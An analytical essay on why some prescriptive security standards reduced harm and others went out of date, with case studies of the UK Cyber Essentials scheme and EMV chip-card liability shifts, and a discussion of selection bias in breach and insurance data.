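# Why some prescriptive security standards reduced harm and others went out of date, and what this implies for AI standards

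## What a security standard is and how to tell whether it worked

A security standard is a written set of requirements for protecting computer systems, data or physical sites, precise enough that an outsider can check whether an organisation meets them. Governments write some standards, such as the American rules for contractors who handle classified documents, and industry bodies write others, such as the payment card companies' rules for shops. An organisation may comply because a law or contract requires it, or because it wants a certificate to show its customers. Each safeguard in a standard, such as a firewall rule, a patching deadline or a second login factor, is called a control.

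Security standards exist largely because other people often bear part of the damage when a firm skimps on security. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) found that the overseers of such standards set them up because they believed market forces alone would not produce adequate safeguards.

Since then, some standards have cut fraud, insurance claims or the time that known flaws stay open, while others have kept firms working on controls that researchers had already turned against. Governments and developers are now writing comparable rules for AI systems, so the reasons for this difference matter.

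### Three types of standard

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sorted rules by the stage of a firm's work at which they intervene: planning, acting or output.

A rule aimed at the acting stage specifies the technology to use or the step to take. Coglianese and Lazer call this technology-based regulation, but in security it is usually called prescriptive. For example, a US directive, since replaced, gave pipeline operators 15 days to patch critical flaws that the government had listed as already being exploited by attackers. *Which Cyber Regulations Fit Which Sectors?* (Healey 2023) discusses it alongside other US cyber rules.

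An outcome-based standard sets the required result and leaves the method to the organisation. In 2003, for example, US financial regulators expected the most important clearing and settlement firms to recover within two hours of a disruption, by whatever method they chose.

A management-based standard applies at the planning stage, requiring an organisation to assess its own risks, write a plan and follow it. For example, the security rule of HIPAA, the American law on health records, requires a hospital to conduct an "accurate and thorough assessment" of the risks to its electronic patient records, then reduce those risks to a reasonable level. Thaw (2014), in *The Efficacy of Cybersecurity Regulation*, treats this rule as a textbook example of a management-based standard.

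The categories overlap. HIPAA's rule also contains specific requirements, such as a unique identifier for every user. A rule that requires patching is prescriptive, however measurable it is, because patching is only a means to security. In 2023, though, Healey counted the 15-day patching deadline as one of the most performance-based cyber rules ever written, because an inspector can measure it.

Coglianese and Lazer also worked out when each type of rule makes sense. Outcome-based rules are workable if government can easily measure the result it cares about. If firms resemble one another and their technology stays stable, government can find a good method once and prescribe it to all of them. Where firms differ and results are hard to measure, the firms know far more than the regulator, and the case for making them plan is strongest, provided the regulator can ensure that they plan seriously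 and carry out their plans. Coglianese and Lazer warn that mandating a technology can remove a firm's incentive to look for a better one.

On this account, computer security is poorly suited to prescriptive rules because software and attackers keep changing. It is also poorly suited to outcome-based rules because breaches are hard to count, so Healey thinks management-based rules suit most of the field. A prescriptive security standard that reduced harm is therefore something of an anomaly and needs explaining.

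### From the rule to lower harm

A standard reduces harm only if it names the right control, organisations adopt it, auditors check that they did, and the control then works in daily use, so that attackers do less damage. Multi-factor login, which requires a password plus something else, such as a code from a phone, shows how each of these steps can fail.

A standard can fall short because of its wording. If a rule requires only "a second factor", a code sent by text message satisfies it as well as a dedicated app does. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, a 2024 meta-review of 18 studies that relate security controls to real incidents, reports Microsoft data in which the app protected accounts better than text messages. In Google's data, text-message prompts were weaker against targeted attacks.

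Organizations can fail to follow a standard even when it is well written. The US Department of Defense at first let its contractors attest to their own compliance with its security rules. In 2019, auditors checked a sample of contractors and found that some had no multi-factor login, among other gaps. The department has since moved many contractors to outside assessment, as Mitch and colleagues recount.

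A control's effect also depends on its daily use. Microsoft found that multi-factor login cut the risk of compromise by 99 per cent per account. Yet when the insurance broker Marsh compared eleven controls across whole organisations, multi-factor login was associated with the smallest reduction in insurance claims. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* suggests patchy roll-out as one explanation. Another is that Marsh's clients are large and attract more capable attackers. Marsh also tested each control on its own, without adjusting for other differences between firms, so those differences may explain part of the ranking.

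Finally, the control may work perfectly while the losses continue. For example, an intruder who exploits a flaw in a remote-access device may never have to log in. The insurer Coalition found that organisations with a particular manufacturer's devices exposed to the internet were three times as likely to file a claim.

The meta-review concludes that how an organisation implements a control matters more than whether it has one, and that mandates for specific controls are therefore unlikely to reduce risk. This is the most direct empirical challenge to prescriptive standards, but it is not conclusive, because the studies compare firms that have a control with firms that lack it and do not measure the effect of requiring it. A prescriptive rule can also specify how a control is implemented. For example, patching speed was among the strongest predictors of claims in the same review, and a rule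 can set a patching deadline in days.

### Two kinds of evidence

An audit report is compliance evidence, which shows that an organisation meets the standard. Breach rates, fraud losses and insurance claims are outcome evidence because they show whether harm fell. Even good compliance evidence shows only that organisations adopted the standard, not that it reduced harm.

The US government has drawn this distinction since at least 2008, when the standards agency NIST issued guidance with separate measures for whether an agency has carried out its security policy, how well its security services perform, and how far security incidents disrupt its work (Route Fifty, *NIST revises guidelines for IT security metrics*, 2008). *Measurement Guide for Information Security* (Schroeder, Trinh and Pillitteri, 2024) has since replaced that edition.

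Much of what is presented as outcome evidence measures real changes that are not themselves reductions in harm, such as a rise in the share of staff with multi-factor login. An analysis in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, calls such measures "attributes" and argues that even perfect knowledge of all of them would only vaguely suggest the probability of a compromise. Governments often don't plan for better evidence. According to the OECD's *Regulating for effectiveness*, fewer than half of its member countries build benchmarks and performance indicators into rules when designing them.

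### Three traps in breach data

Suppose an industry has 2,000 firms. Half are careful, and each of these has a 2 per cent chance of a breach in a given year. The other half are careless, and each has a 10 per cent chance. A new certificate has no effect on security, but careful firms are more likely to get it, so 750 of them do, compared with 250 of the careless firms.

| | Careful firms | Careless firms | Total breaches |
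| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 certified | 750 firms, 15 breaches | 250 firms, 25 breaches | 40 |
| 1,000 uncertified | 250 firms, 5 breaches | 750 firms, 75 breaches | 80 |

In this example, certified firms are breached half as often as the others even though the certificate had no effect. This is a selection effect, because careful firms are more likely to get certified. Comparing only careful firms would reveal it (2 per cent in both rows), but researchers usually can't tell which firms are careful. Comparing the same firms before and after certification would also work, as long as nothing else changed in the meantime.

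Real data show the same pattern. In one study in the meta-review, 69 per cent of ransomware victims with multi-factor login paid the ransom, compared with 81 per cent of those without it. Multi-factor login has no obvious effect on whether a company can rebuild its systems, so the more likely explanation is that the firms that had adopted it were better run in general.

Selection can also make a certificate look harmful. In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman checked more than 500,000 leading websites against safety ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service on whose advisory board he sat. Among sites with a seal from the privacy certifier TRUSTe, 5.4 per cent were rated untrustworthy, against 2.5 per cent of the rest. Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* explains that TRUSTe did little vetting, so the seal attracted sites that needed help to appear trustworthy.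 The direction of this selection bias depends a good deal on how hard the certificate is to get.

Under-reporting is the second problem. Firms have reasons to keep quiet about breaches, and a firm that installs better monitoring to pass an audit may well discover more of them and so look worse. This problem affected Thaw's comparison of American organisations from 2000 to 2010, which used a public database whose curators apparently relied mainly on news reports and public information requests. He found that organisations under both management-based federal rules and more directive state laws did substantially better at preventing breaches than organisations under either alone. But the state laws were breach notification laws, which were also the main reason firms reported breaches at all. Thaw measured only relative changes over time to reduce the resulting bias, but it's still hard to be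 sure how much of the difference came from security and how much from disclosure.

The third trap is that attackers switch targets. Take 100 certified and 100 uncertified firms, each group with ten breaches a year, and suppose this time that the certificate does make a firm harder to break into. Attackers give up on three certified firms and break into three uncertified ones instead. Certified firms now have seven breaches and uncertified firms have thirteen. Comparing the groups suggests that the certificate prevents almost half of all breaches, but the total is still twenty because the certified firms' gain came from breaches shifting to uncertified firms. The total matters most to a public authority, and a study of certified firms alone can't measure it.

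### How standards go bad

A standard can work in its first years and fail later. It ossifies when it keeps requiring or rewarding a control after evidence shows that the control no longer helps, or when it fails to add a control that firms now need. In pollution law, for example, Coglianese and Lazer describe how firms that had to invest in a particular control technology may come to rely on it and neglect process changes that would have reduced their use of polluting chemicals. Flexible wording does not always prevent ossification. In at least one outcome-based American regime, the guidance went without review for over a decade.

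Dilution is the loosening of a rule by those it binds, once it becomes a burden to them. The pressure to do this is strongest where an industry writes its own rules. Mitch and colleagues expect a voluntary, industry-run certificate to have more lenient requirements, because strict ones would deter participants. They also cite a review of the electricity industry's cybersecurity standards, which fell short of the best practice set out by a leading standards organisation. That shows leniency rather than loosening over time, but the motive is much the same.

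Ossification takes two forms that call for different remedies. In the first, nobody has revised the standard. A revision trigger, meaning a date or event that obliges the standard's keeper to review it, can deal with that. In the second, the standard has been revised but practice hasn't changed. For example, a standards body may delete a control from its new edition, but suppliers who want contracts keep it because auditors still use the old checklist and customers' purchasing questionnaires still include it.

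Practice can also go beyond the written rules. Thaw found security chiefs treating the US Federal Trade Commission's complaints against particular companies as rules for everyone, although no statute or regulation made them so. One described using the case against TJX, the owner of TJ Maxx, to support security practices in his own company. Judging a standard by its revision dates alone misses these differences between text and practice.

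### Prescription or flexibility

The broadest recent comparison of American security regimes is a RAND study by Mitch and colleagues, which covers seven regimes in fields including nuclear power, electricity, health care and payment cards. They looked at how each began, who runs it and what makes firms comply. They also reviewed the literature and conducted 17 interviews with people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity.

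RAND's researchers found advantages in both prescriptive and flexible rules. Prescriptive rules leave little to argue about, and one security manager said this made the rules for classified work easier to follow. Other interviewees thought such rules too rigid, and a cybersecurity expert complained that firms tick the boxes and assume they are safe. RAND gives the example of a required fence, which makes sense around a chemical plant but not around a university campus where one building holds dangerous chemicals. Locks and access checks on that building would protect the chemicals better. Flexible rules allow for this, but somebody has to read every plan and judge whether it is good enough. Assessors may disagree, and small firms often lack the staff to write a decent plan. Many regimes combine the two kinds of rules.

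The study found too little public data on how secure the regulated organisations are to draw firm conclusions about which approach gives the best security. Its clearest results are about adoption, where firms comply less without independent checks. These results are useful for designing audits, but they don't show whether the standards reduced breaches.

Healey (2026), in *New Innovations for Agility in Cyber Regulation and Compliance*, thinks regulators face a problem whichever kind of rule they choose. Security outcomes are "immensely difficult to measure", so a regulator can rarely demand them. Specified means, such as the pipeline operators' 15-day deadline, are easy to measure but far too specific for firms whose systems and risks differ. General language leaves firms unsure whether they have complied. When the Pentagon told defence companies to correct flaws "in a timely manner", a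 company that took a month could not know whether the Pentagon would later decide that it should have taken a week.

Healey sees continuous testing as a solution. Netflix deliberately knocks parts of its own systems offline, so its engineers have to build services that keep working when that happens. A company that does this can show a regulator that it handled ten outages that day, which is far closer to evidence of outcomes than a written recovery plan. Firms can also pay for constant simulated attacks (Healey advises a company that sells them). Outages are easier to test than attacks, because a company can cause an outage at will and time the recovery, but it can only simulate attackers. Healey says that most regulated organisations lack the maturity and money to do all this, so for now most of them will keep following written rules.

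## Cyber Essentials: five basic controls for British organisations

Cyber Essentials is a British government scheme that certifies organisations that have five basic security controls in place. Its rules are short enough for a firm with no security staff to follow. They are also prescriptive, as IASME, the company that runs the scheme, describes them in *The reality of cyber risk*. Unusually for a security standard, there is evidence about its outcomes. Ministers cite insurance data in which certified organisations were 92 per cent less likely to make a claim.

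### How the scheme works

The five controls came out of real investigations. CESG, the forerunner of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), looked into attacks on several large organisations and found that capable attackers had used fairly ordinary techniques. According to Anne W, in *A decade of Cyber Essentials*, CESG concluded that one or more of just five controls would have stopped the attacks from progressing. Industry bodies then proposed many more. Officials judged each proposal against a single scenario, an attack from the internet with publicly known tools, as NCSC's *Cyber Essentials brochure* recounts. They also knew that every extra control would make the scheme harder and more expensive, and they ended up with the original five:

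- Firewalls, which let in only the network traffic that an organisation needs.
- Secure configuration, such as changing default passwords and switching off unused services.
- User access control, so that only authorised people have accounts and each account opens only what its owner needs.
- Malware protection, which keeps malicious software from running.
- Security update management, which means installing the fixes that suppliers release for known flaws.

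The government launched the scheme in June 2014. From that October, it required a certificate from suppliers bidding for central government contracts involving personal information or certain technical products and services.

Cyber Essentials has two levels. For the basic one, an organisation fills in an online questionnaire, a board member signs it off and an assessor reviews the answers. Cyber Essentials Plus has the same requirements, but an assessor also tests a sample of the organisation's systems. Both certificates last a year. Five bodies ran the scheme until April 2020, when IASME became NCSC's sole partner. By early 2024, IASME had licensed more than 340 companies to certify organisations, according to Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), a study for the government.

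About two thirds of current certificates rest on the questionnaire alone, which is a weak form of checking, as the Pentagon found when its contractors vouched for themselves. *Mind the security gap*, a 2023 thesis at the University of Strathclyde, surveyed large organisations, went through the assessment questions and the tests for the Plus level one by one, and interviewed a former assessor. It concluded that customers could not rely on either level as independent assurance, and that both had problems in large organisations. Some British organisations had suffered high-profile attacks while holding a certificate, but these cases are little evidence of the scheme's average effect, since even a very good standard would leave some certified organisations exposed.

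### The insurance figures

The first official figure, in NCSC's annual review for 2023, was based on claims from 2022. Certified organisations made 80 per cent fewer claims than others that had the same insurance policy but no certificate. By October 2024 the figure was 92 per cent. In her speech *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, Clark, then cyber security minister, said the government could "now prove" that the scheme improves security.

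The 92 per cent figure comes from the provider of the free cyber insurance that accompanies certification. AIG underwrites the policy, according to IASME's *Cyber Liability Insurance*. The official statements that cite the figure compare organisations "with" and "without" Cyber Essentials, but none gives the number of claims, the years covered, or the size and sector of the organisations in each group. Some attribute the figure to organisations that have the controls "in place", which isn't the same as holding a certificate. In a 2023 government survey, a fifth of businesses reported following the rules in all five areas, but only a tiny fraction of those had certificates.

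Selection alone is unlikely to produce a gap this large. In the earlier example of 2,000 firms, a useless certificate seemed to halve breaches. The certified group in that example had a third as many careless firms as the other group, so the apparent reduction could never exceed 67 per cent, however often careless firms suffered breaches. A 92 per cent gap from selection alone would require much sharper sorting, with careless firms making up, say, 4 per cent of the certified group and 50 per cent of the other.

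Selection may not be the only source of bias, because insurance data record claims rather than attacks. A certified firm gets its policy free with the certificate and may forget that it has one. An uncertified firm with the same policy presumably bought it, perhaps because it expected trouble, and is more likely to remember it when something goes wrong. If selection halves the claims and this difference in claiming halves them again, the certificate would account for the remaining fall from 25 to 8, a 68 per cent reduction, which would still be an excellent result for five basic controls.

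The missing claim counts matter as much as the missing comparison. If certified organisations made two claims where the comparison group's rate implied 25, the reduction would be 92 per cent. Three more claims would lower it to 80 per cent. Without the counts, an outsider can't tell whether the rise from the 2023 figure to the 2024 one is noise or reflects thousands of claims.

Two findings suggest that careful organisations seek out the certificate. Pye Tait asked certificate holders to rate, from one to ten, how far they would have put each control in place without the scheme, and the averages ran from 8.4 to 9.2. Certificate holders were also more than twice as likely as uncertified organisations to use ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security (26 per cent against 11 per cent). But 35 per cent gave government contracts as their main reason for first getting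 certified, so they did not simply volunteer. Applicants still state their reason on the form, so an insurer could compare claims from organisations that had to certify with claims from those that chose to. That would be a much better test than the one behind the 92 per cent figure.

The closest thing to such a test comes from St. James's Place, a wealth management firm that began requiring Cyber Essentials Plus across its network of partner firms in 2023. The firm's head of cyber security reported a fall of around 80 per cent in security incidents, in Government Technology's *Ten years of Cyber Essentials*. Because the whole network had to certify, the fall can't be explained by more careful firms choosing to do so. But the company counted the incidents itself, described no comparison group, and may well have tightened other security measures at the same time. Together, the insurance and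 network data make it likely that certification reduces incidents, though probably by less than 92 per cent.

### What the 2024 evaluation measured

Clark also drew on the Pye Tait evaluation, which her department published on the day of her speech. Pye Tait surveyed 606 organisations that held or had once held a certificate, and 516 that never had. It also interviewed 33 of the certificate holders and wrote three case studies.

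The evaluators considered surveying organisations before certification and again at least a year later, which would have dealt better with selection bias. They compared two groups instead because it was quicker and the scheme had already run for years. They also decided against measuring successful attacks, reasoning that attacks are infrequent and organisations may not disclose them, so the evaluation contains no breach rates for either group.

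Pye Tait's evidence is mostly opinion. Of the certificate holders, 82 per cent were confident that the controls had improved their protection against common threats, and 85 per cent thought the scheme had improved their understanding of the risks. Yet organisations that had never held a certificate reported similarly high understanding and confidence. Pye Tait attributed this to overconfidence among the uncertified, which may be right, but certificate holders could be overconfident too. In that case, the 82 per cent would be weak evidence of better security. Certificate holders were more worried about a successful attack, rating their concern at 5.8 out of 10, against 3.7 for the others.

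Respondents were far less sure about the effect on incidents. Clark told her audience that organisations which require certificates from third parties have fewer third-party incidents, but in the survey 8 per cent of certificate holders had noticed fewer incidents since using the scheme to manage supplier risk, and 57 per cent found it too difficult to judge.

One large company learned through the scheme that it had 500 to 600 machines at the end of their supported life, which nobody had been monitoring. Of 53 organisations that had ISO 27001 but not Cyber Essentials, 42 per cent said they met only some of the five controls. ISO 27001 is largely a management-based standard, so this is a small piece of evidence that a short prescriptive list can catch gaps that an organisation's own risk planning leaves open.

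Both samples also have problems. IASME and the certification companies sent certificate holders the survey link, so nobody knows how many organisations received it or which ones ignored it. For the other group, interviewers phoned 8,845 organisations and 491 took part.

### Testing the controls against known flaws

Another way to test a standard is to work out which known attacks its controls would stop. *Cyber Security Controls Effectiveness* (Such, Vidler and colleagues, 2015), a government-funded study at Lancaster University, used this method. The researchers drew 200 flaws at random from the 2013 and 2014 lists of CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, including only flaws that an attacker could exploit over the internet with readily available tools. They modelled the networks of four small and medium-sized firms from interviews and judged for each flaw whether the controls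 would stop an attack. They did not attack any real systems.

The controls fully dealt with 131 of the 200 flaws, partly dealt with 61 and failed against 8. *Basic Cyber Hygiene*, by Such, Ciholas and colleagues, later reported figures of 95, 40 and 2 for the 137 flaws that applied to at least one of the four firms. In both cases, the controls fully dealt with about two thirds of the flaws. The scheme's supporters usually quote 99 per cent, which includes the partial cases. In nearly all of those, the firm was open to attack until the supplier released a fix and the firm installed it.

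The Lancaster researchers also found that all of the attacks would have succeeded against a firm with none of the five controls. But many uncertified firms already have a firewall and antivirus software, so the benefit of getting certified is smaller than the benefit of having the controls.

Patching contributed most to stopping attacks and access control least. But the researchers assumed that firms apply fixes correctly and on time, though they acknowledged that firms often don't. They also left out phishing, malicious insiders and targeted attacks.

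Badva, Das Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls*, filled part of that gap by studying real breaches, including many that began with phishing. Awais Rashid worked on this study and both earlier ones, so they are not fully independent. A security company gave the researchers reports on 50 incidents, of which 45 had enough detail to use. For each of these, they drew a fault tree, a diagram that traces the damage back through the events that led to it, and marked the points where a control would have blocked the next step.

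One case was an attack by the ransomware group Black Basta, which stole an organisation's data and shut down its servers. The incident report did not establish whether the attackers got in through a software flaw or a phishing email. The researchers still found that secure configuration would have stopped the first malicious program from running, access control would have stopped it from creating new user accounts, and a firewall could have blocked the later remote connections.

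Across the 45 cases, the five controls could have stopped most attacks at the first stage. Once attackers got further inside, organisations often also needed backups, staff training, and logging and monitoring, which are not among the five. This judgement was made in hindsight and assumes that the controls would have worked as intended. Patching mattered less than in the Lancaster tests, which is unsurprising, since those tests started from a list of software flaws.

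These results fit the designers' aim at launch, which was to deal with the "bottom 80%" of remote threats. NCSC compares such attacks to a thief trying a front door to see if it is unlocked. On its overview page, *Cyber Essentials scheme*, the government promises help against "almost all cyber threats", but Pye Tait more accurately says that the scheme does not address advanced, targeted attacks, and that organisations facing them need further measures.

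### How the requirements change

Experts from NCSC and IASME review the requirements every year, according to IASME's *Upcoming Changes to the Cyber Essentials scheme* (2025). Government Technology reports that they consider feedback from customers and assessors as well as changes in technology. Because the reviews are annual, a revision doesn't have to wait for a particular event. Government Technology does not list insurance claims or breach data among the inputs, which is odd given how much weight ministers put on the claims figure.

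IASME announced the latest requirements in November 2025. Its *Important Update* (2026) reported in February that NCSC had made further changes to the marking scheme and the certification process. The new rules apply to all assessments started on or after 27 April 2026, which use a new question set, Danzell, in place of Willow.

Several of the changes close gaps that let an organisation pass without being well protected. Applicants can no longer leave cloud services out of the assessment, according to *Cyber Essentials changes from April 2026*, a guide for businesses in Northern Ireland. The Lancaster report had already described cloud services as within scope in 2015, so this tightened an existing principle. The security company DigitalXRAID also lists a major change to how assessors mark multi-factor login, and new rules that automatically fail applicants for certain lapses in installing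 security updates. The new version also encourages organisations to replace passwords with passkeys (login credentials that a device stores), fingerprint or face recognition, or hardware tokens, and puts more weight on regular, tested backups.

Certificates expire after a year, so practice is unlikely to lag far behind changes to the rules. An organisation that certified under the old rules in early April 2026 has to meet the new ones in 2027 or lose its certificate. Customers that ask suppliers for a current certificate don't need to update their questionnaires when the rules change.

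The five control areas have not changed since 2014. Anne W defends this by arguing that even sophisticated attackers still exploit basic weaknesses, and the Bristol University analysis of 45 breaches largely supports this. The analysis also makes backups the strongest candidate for a sixth control. The existing five are all meant to keep attackers out, but a firm whose files a ransomware gang has encrypted needs a way to get them back. The 2026 version stresses backups but does not make them a control area. This omission could be an early sign that the scheme is going out of date, or the designers could still be making their original trade-off, since every addition raises the cost for the small firms that the scheme most needs to reach.

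The standard shows little sign of dilution. The government owns it, and the 2026 changes made it harder to pass. Those changes may have led a few members to leave. The implied renewal rate was about 85 per cent in the quarter when the new rules began. That was the lowest in a series that starts in 2024, but only slightly below the 86 per cent recorded in the same quarter a year before.

### Take-up

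In February 2024 just over 31,000 organisations held a certificate, fewer than 1 per cent of the more than 5 million eligible, according to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*. The latest official count, in DSIT's *DCMS cyber security newsletter* (2026), is 61,430 certificates in the year to June 2026. That total counts organisations with Cyber Essentials Plus twice, because they must get the basic certificate first. There were 46,245 basic certificates, about 40 per cent more than two years earlier but still equal to less than 1 per cent of all British businesses.

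However, most British businesses have no employees, so the total number of businesses may not be the right comparison. CyberSmart's *Cyber Essentials Statistics* (2026) compares the number of certificates with the 1.4 million businesses that have staff. CyberSmart sells certification, but its calculation uses published government data.

| Employees | Certificates, year to June 2026 | Share of businesses with staff | Share a year earlier |
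| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 250 or more | 4,302 | 51.6% | 45.6% |
| 50 to 249 | 9,151 | 23.8% | 20.2% |
| 10 to 49 | 16,237 | 7.4% | 6.2% |
| Under 10 | 16,555 | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| All | 46,245 | 3.3% | 2.7% |

The shares are probably somewhat too high, especially for large employers. One organisation can hold several certificates, and the certificate counts include public bodies and charities, while the business totals do not. Even so, the scheme has clearly spread furthest among large organisations, which are the most likely to have security staff already, and has hardly reached the smallest firms.

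Low take-up limits how much the scheme can reduce harm nationally. If every employer faced the same risk and certification prevented 92 per cent of incidents, certifying 3.3 per cent of employers would cut the national total by about 3 per cent. The true figure could be higher, because large organisations have more to lose. It could be lower if attackers switch to uncertified firms, which is easy for the opportunistic criminals behind common attacks.

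The government is now trying to reach smaller firms through their customers. Its Cyber Resilience Pledge, formally launched in July 2026, commits large companies to requiring Cyber Essentials in their supply chains. More than 230 businesses had signed by November. That month DCMS's *New Government-backed cyber security protections could save UK businesses thousands* (2026) announced a 75 per cent discount for small and medium-sized firms, cutting the price to between £80 and £125 plus tax. Signatories can also refer suppliers for free certification.

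Cyber Essentials is still voluntary, except for the government contracts that require it. Joseph Jarnecki, a researcher at the defence think tank RUSI, told The Record in 2024 that the government had offered plenty of incentives but no penalties. But he wasn't sure that making the scheme compulsory would justify the cost of enforcing it.

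## Chip payment cards and the shift of fraud liability

The payment card networks got shops to adopt the EMV security standard by changing who pays for fraud, without making the standard compulsory or sending in inspectors. EMV, named after Europay, Mastercard and Visa, specifies how a card's chip and a shop's terminal communicate during a payment.

### Why a chip is harder to copy than a stripe

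A magnetic stripe holds the card number, the expiry date and a few codes that help the bank recognise the card. Because these data are the same at every payment, anyone who reads the stripe once can write it onto a blank card, which terminals cannot distinguish from the original. Criminals collect the data by hiding readers in the card slots of cash machines and ticket machines, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the trade body for British banks.

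A chip is a tiny computer with a secret key that never leaves it. Only the bank that issued the card can also work out the key. A payment then runs as follows:

1. The terminal sends the chip the details of the payment, including the amount, the date and a random number.
2. The chip adds a counter, which goes up by one with each payment, and uses its key to compute a short code from all of these.
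3. The terminal passes the details and the code to the bank.
4. The bank repeats the calculation with the same key and approves the payment only if the codes match.

A criminal who records all this has a code that works for only one payment, because the random number and the counter change with each payment and nobody can compute a new code without the key.

The chip's code stops thieves from copying a card but not from using a stolen one, which is why Britain paired the chip with a PIN. It also doesn't hide the card number, which a thief can still type into a website. The card industry has separate rules for how merchants must protect the card numbers they store.

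### Who pays for a cloned card

Under the old arrangement, the bank that issued a card usually paid when someone used a copy of it in a shop, so the shop gained nothing from a better terminal. The liability shift moved the loss to whichever side had the weaker equipment. The shop's bank pays if the card has a chip but the shop can read only stripes, and it normally passes the cost to the shop. The issuing bank pays if the shop has a chip terminal but the card has only a stripe. In Britain the shift came with chip and PIN, which went live on 1 January 2005 and became compulsory in equipped stores in February 2006 (Pinsent Masons, *Chip and PIN hits credit card fraud, says APACS*, 2006). The United States followed in October 2015.

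The rule works without an audit because the payment record shows whether the terminal read the chip or the stripe. When a customer disputes a payment, the issuing bank, whose own money is at stake, can check the record and charge the payment back.

An American shop with $500,000 a year in face-to-face card sales in 2015 could expect about $500 a year in counterfeit card fraud. Gerdes, Greene and Liu (2018), in the Federal Reserve study *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016*, put in-person fraud at about 12 cents per $100, of which counterfeit cards made up roughly five sixths, or 10 cents. The average fraudulent in-person payment was $117, so $500 is four or five payments. If a chip terminal cost $1,000 with installation and lasted five years, the shop would spend $200 a year on it. Before the liability shift, that spending would have saved $500 a year for the banks that issued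 the cards, whereas after the shift it would leave the shop $300 a year better off.

A café with $100,000 of card sales might expect to lose only $100 to fraud and so keep its old terminal. But criminals with cloned cards go where the cards still work. Once shops with half of all card sales have chip terminals, the same amount of fraud falls on the other half, and the café's expected loss doubles to $200. When shops with three quarters of sales have them, it reaches $400 and the café buys one too. Some criminals would give up or go online instead, so the expected loss would rise more slowly than this. Even so, criminals' switching of targets, which makes breach data hard to interpret, helps to spread this standard.

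### Britain, 2004 to 2025

The table shows losses on British cards in millions of pounds, with the loss per £100 of card spending in brackets.

| | 2004 | 2008 | 2016 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counterfeit cards | 129.7 (3.6p) | 169.8 (3.3p) | 36.9 (0.5p) | 4.7 (0.05p) |
| Lost or stolen cards | 114.4 (3.2p) | 54.1 (1.1p) | 96.3 (1.3p) | 109.8 (1.1p) |
| Online, phone and mail order | 150.8 (4.2p) | 328.4 (6.5p) | 432.3 (5.9p) | 423.5 (4.1p) |
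| All card fraud | 504 (14.1p) | 609.9 (12p) | 618.1 (8.4p) | 594.9 (5.7p) |

The figures for 2004 and 2008 come from APACS, then the payments industry's trade body. Electronic Payments International published the breakdown by type. Pinsent Masons' *Card fraud in 2004 cost £504 million in UK* (2005) and ITPro's *Card-not-present fraud up 13 per cent* give the totals. Finextra's *UK online banking crime rises as card and cheque fraud falls* (2007) and MPA's *2008 fraud figures announced by APACS* give the overall loss rates. The figures in the later columns come from UK Finance. The overall rates imply card spending of about £360 billion in 2004 and £1,040 billion in 2025, and the pence figures for each type of fraud are calculated from those amounts.

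Counterfeit fraud fell by a quarter in 2005, the first year of the new system, but by 2008 it had climbed to 31 per cent above its 2004 level. British cards still carried a stripe so that they would work abroad. Gangs copied the stripes in Britain, often at petrol stations, according to American Banker's *Losses Mount As Fraudsters Evade UK Chip Card Protections* (2008). They then used the clones in countries without chip terminals. By 2007, fraud abroad made up 39 per cent of all card fraud losses, as Finextra's *Card fraud abroad pushes UK losses up 25%* reported. As other countries adopted the chip, the clones stopped working there too, and counterfeit losses have since fallen by 97 per cent from their 2008 level.

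An evaluation that ended in 2008 would have found more counterfeit fraud than before chip cards were introduced. The standard's benefit depended on how many countries adopted it, and widespread adoption took more than a decade.

### Did the fraud only move?

Pinsent Masons' *Chip and PIN sends card fraud online in the UK* (2005) reports APACS's view that the new system had forced fraudsters to move online. Online, phone and mail order fraud rose from £70.2 million in the first half of 2004 to £90.6 million in the first half of 2005, while total card fraud fell from £252.6 million to £219.4 million. Other kinds of card fraud therefore fell by £53.6 million, so even if the whole £20.4 million rise in remote fraud was displacement, it offset only 38 per cent of that fall.

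Much of the rise in remote fraud would probably have happened anyway. It grew by 24 per cent in 2004, before the system went live, and by about 21 per cent a year on average from 2004 to 2008. Large-scale displacement should have made it grow faster. Pinsent Masons' *UK banking fraud losses rise* reports that remote fraud had risen 207 per cent since 2001 while e-commerce transactions had risen 415 per cent, so fraud per transaction was falling.

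The first year of American data looks worse for the standard. Between 2015 and 2016, chip payments rose from 3.2 to 26.4 per cent of in-person card payments by value, and counterfeit fraud fell from $3.05 billion to $2.62 billion. In-person fraud of all kinds fell from $3.68 billion to $2.91 billion, but remote fraud rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. Some of the rise in remote fraud reflects growth in spending. If both fraud rates had stayed at their 2015 levels, in-person fraud in 2016 would have been about $0.9 billion higher and remote fraud about $0.8 billion lower. The increase in the remote fraud rate therefore offset nearly nine tenths of the reduction in in-person fraud, and the overall fraud rate barely moved, from 13.55 to 13.46 cents per $100.

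Gerdes and colleagues caution that two years of data allow only limited conclusions. Remote fraud in the United States was also rising before chip cards arrived. On debit cards, the remote fraud rate rose from about 10 cents per $100 in 2012 to about 16 cents in 2015.

The British figures cover a much longer period, and they don't support the claim that chips only moved fraud elsewhere. Remote fraud took 4.2p of every £100 spent on cards in 2004 and 4.1p in 2025, although far more of the spending is now online. Over the same period, losses from counterfeit cards almost disappeared and the overall fraud rate fell by 60 per cent. Chips don't explain all of that fall, since banks now use software that blocks many suspicious payments. The 2004 baseline is also a little high, because the roll-out put unusually many new cards in the post and thieves stole some. But a good part of the fall is real,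 even though some fraud did move.

### Strong customer authentication

Chips did little to protect online payments, which still relied on a fixed card number that anyone could reuse. The card networks had voluntary online checks by 2008, such as Verified by Visa, but shops and customers were slow to adopt them. The European Union went further and required strong customer authentication by law, which means payers must prove their identity in two independent ways, such as with a password and a phone. For remote payments, the resulting code must also be specific to the amount and the payee, which applies the chip's main idea to online shopping.

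Banks and other payment providers can skip the check for some payments, including small contactless ones and online ones they judge low-risk. If they do, they are liable for unauthorised payments, so here too the party that chooses weaker protection bears the loss.

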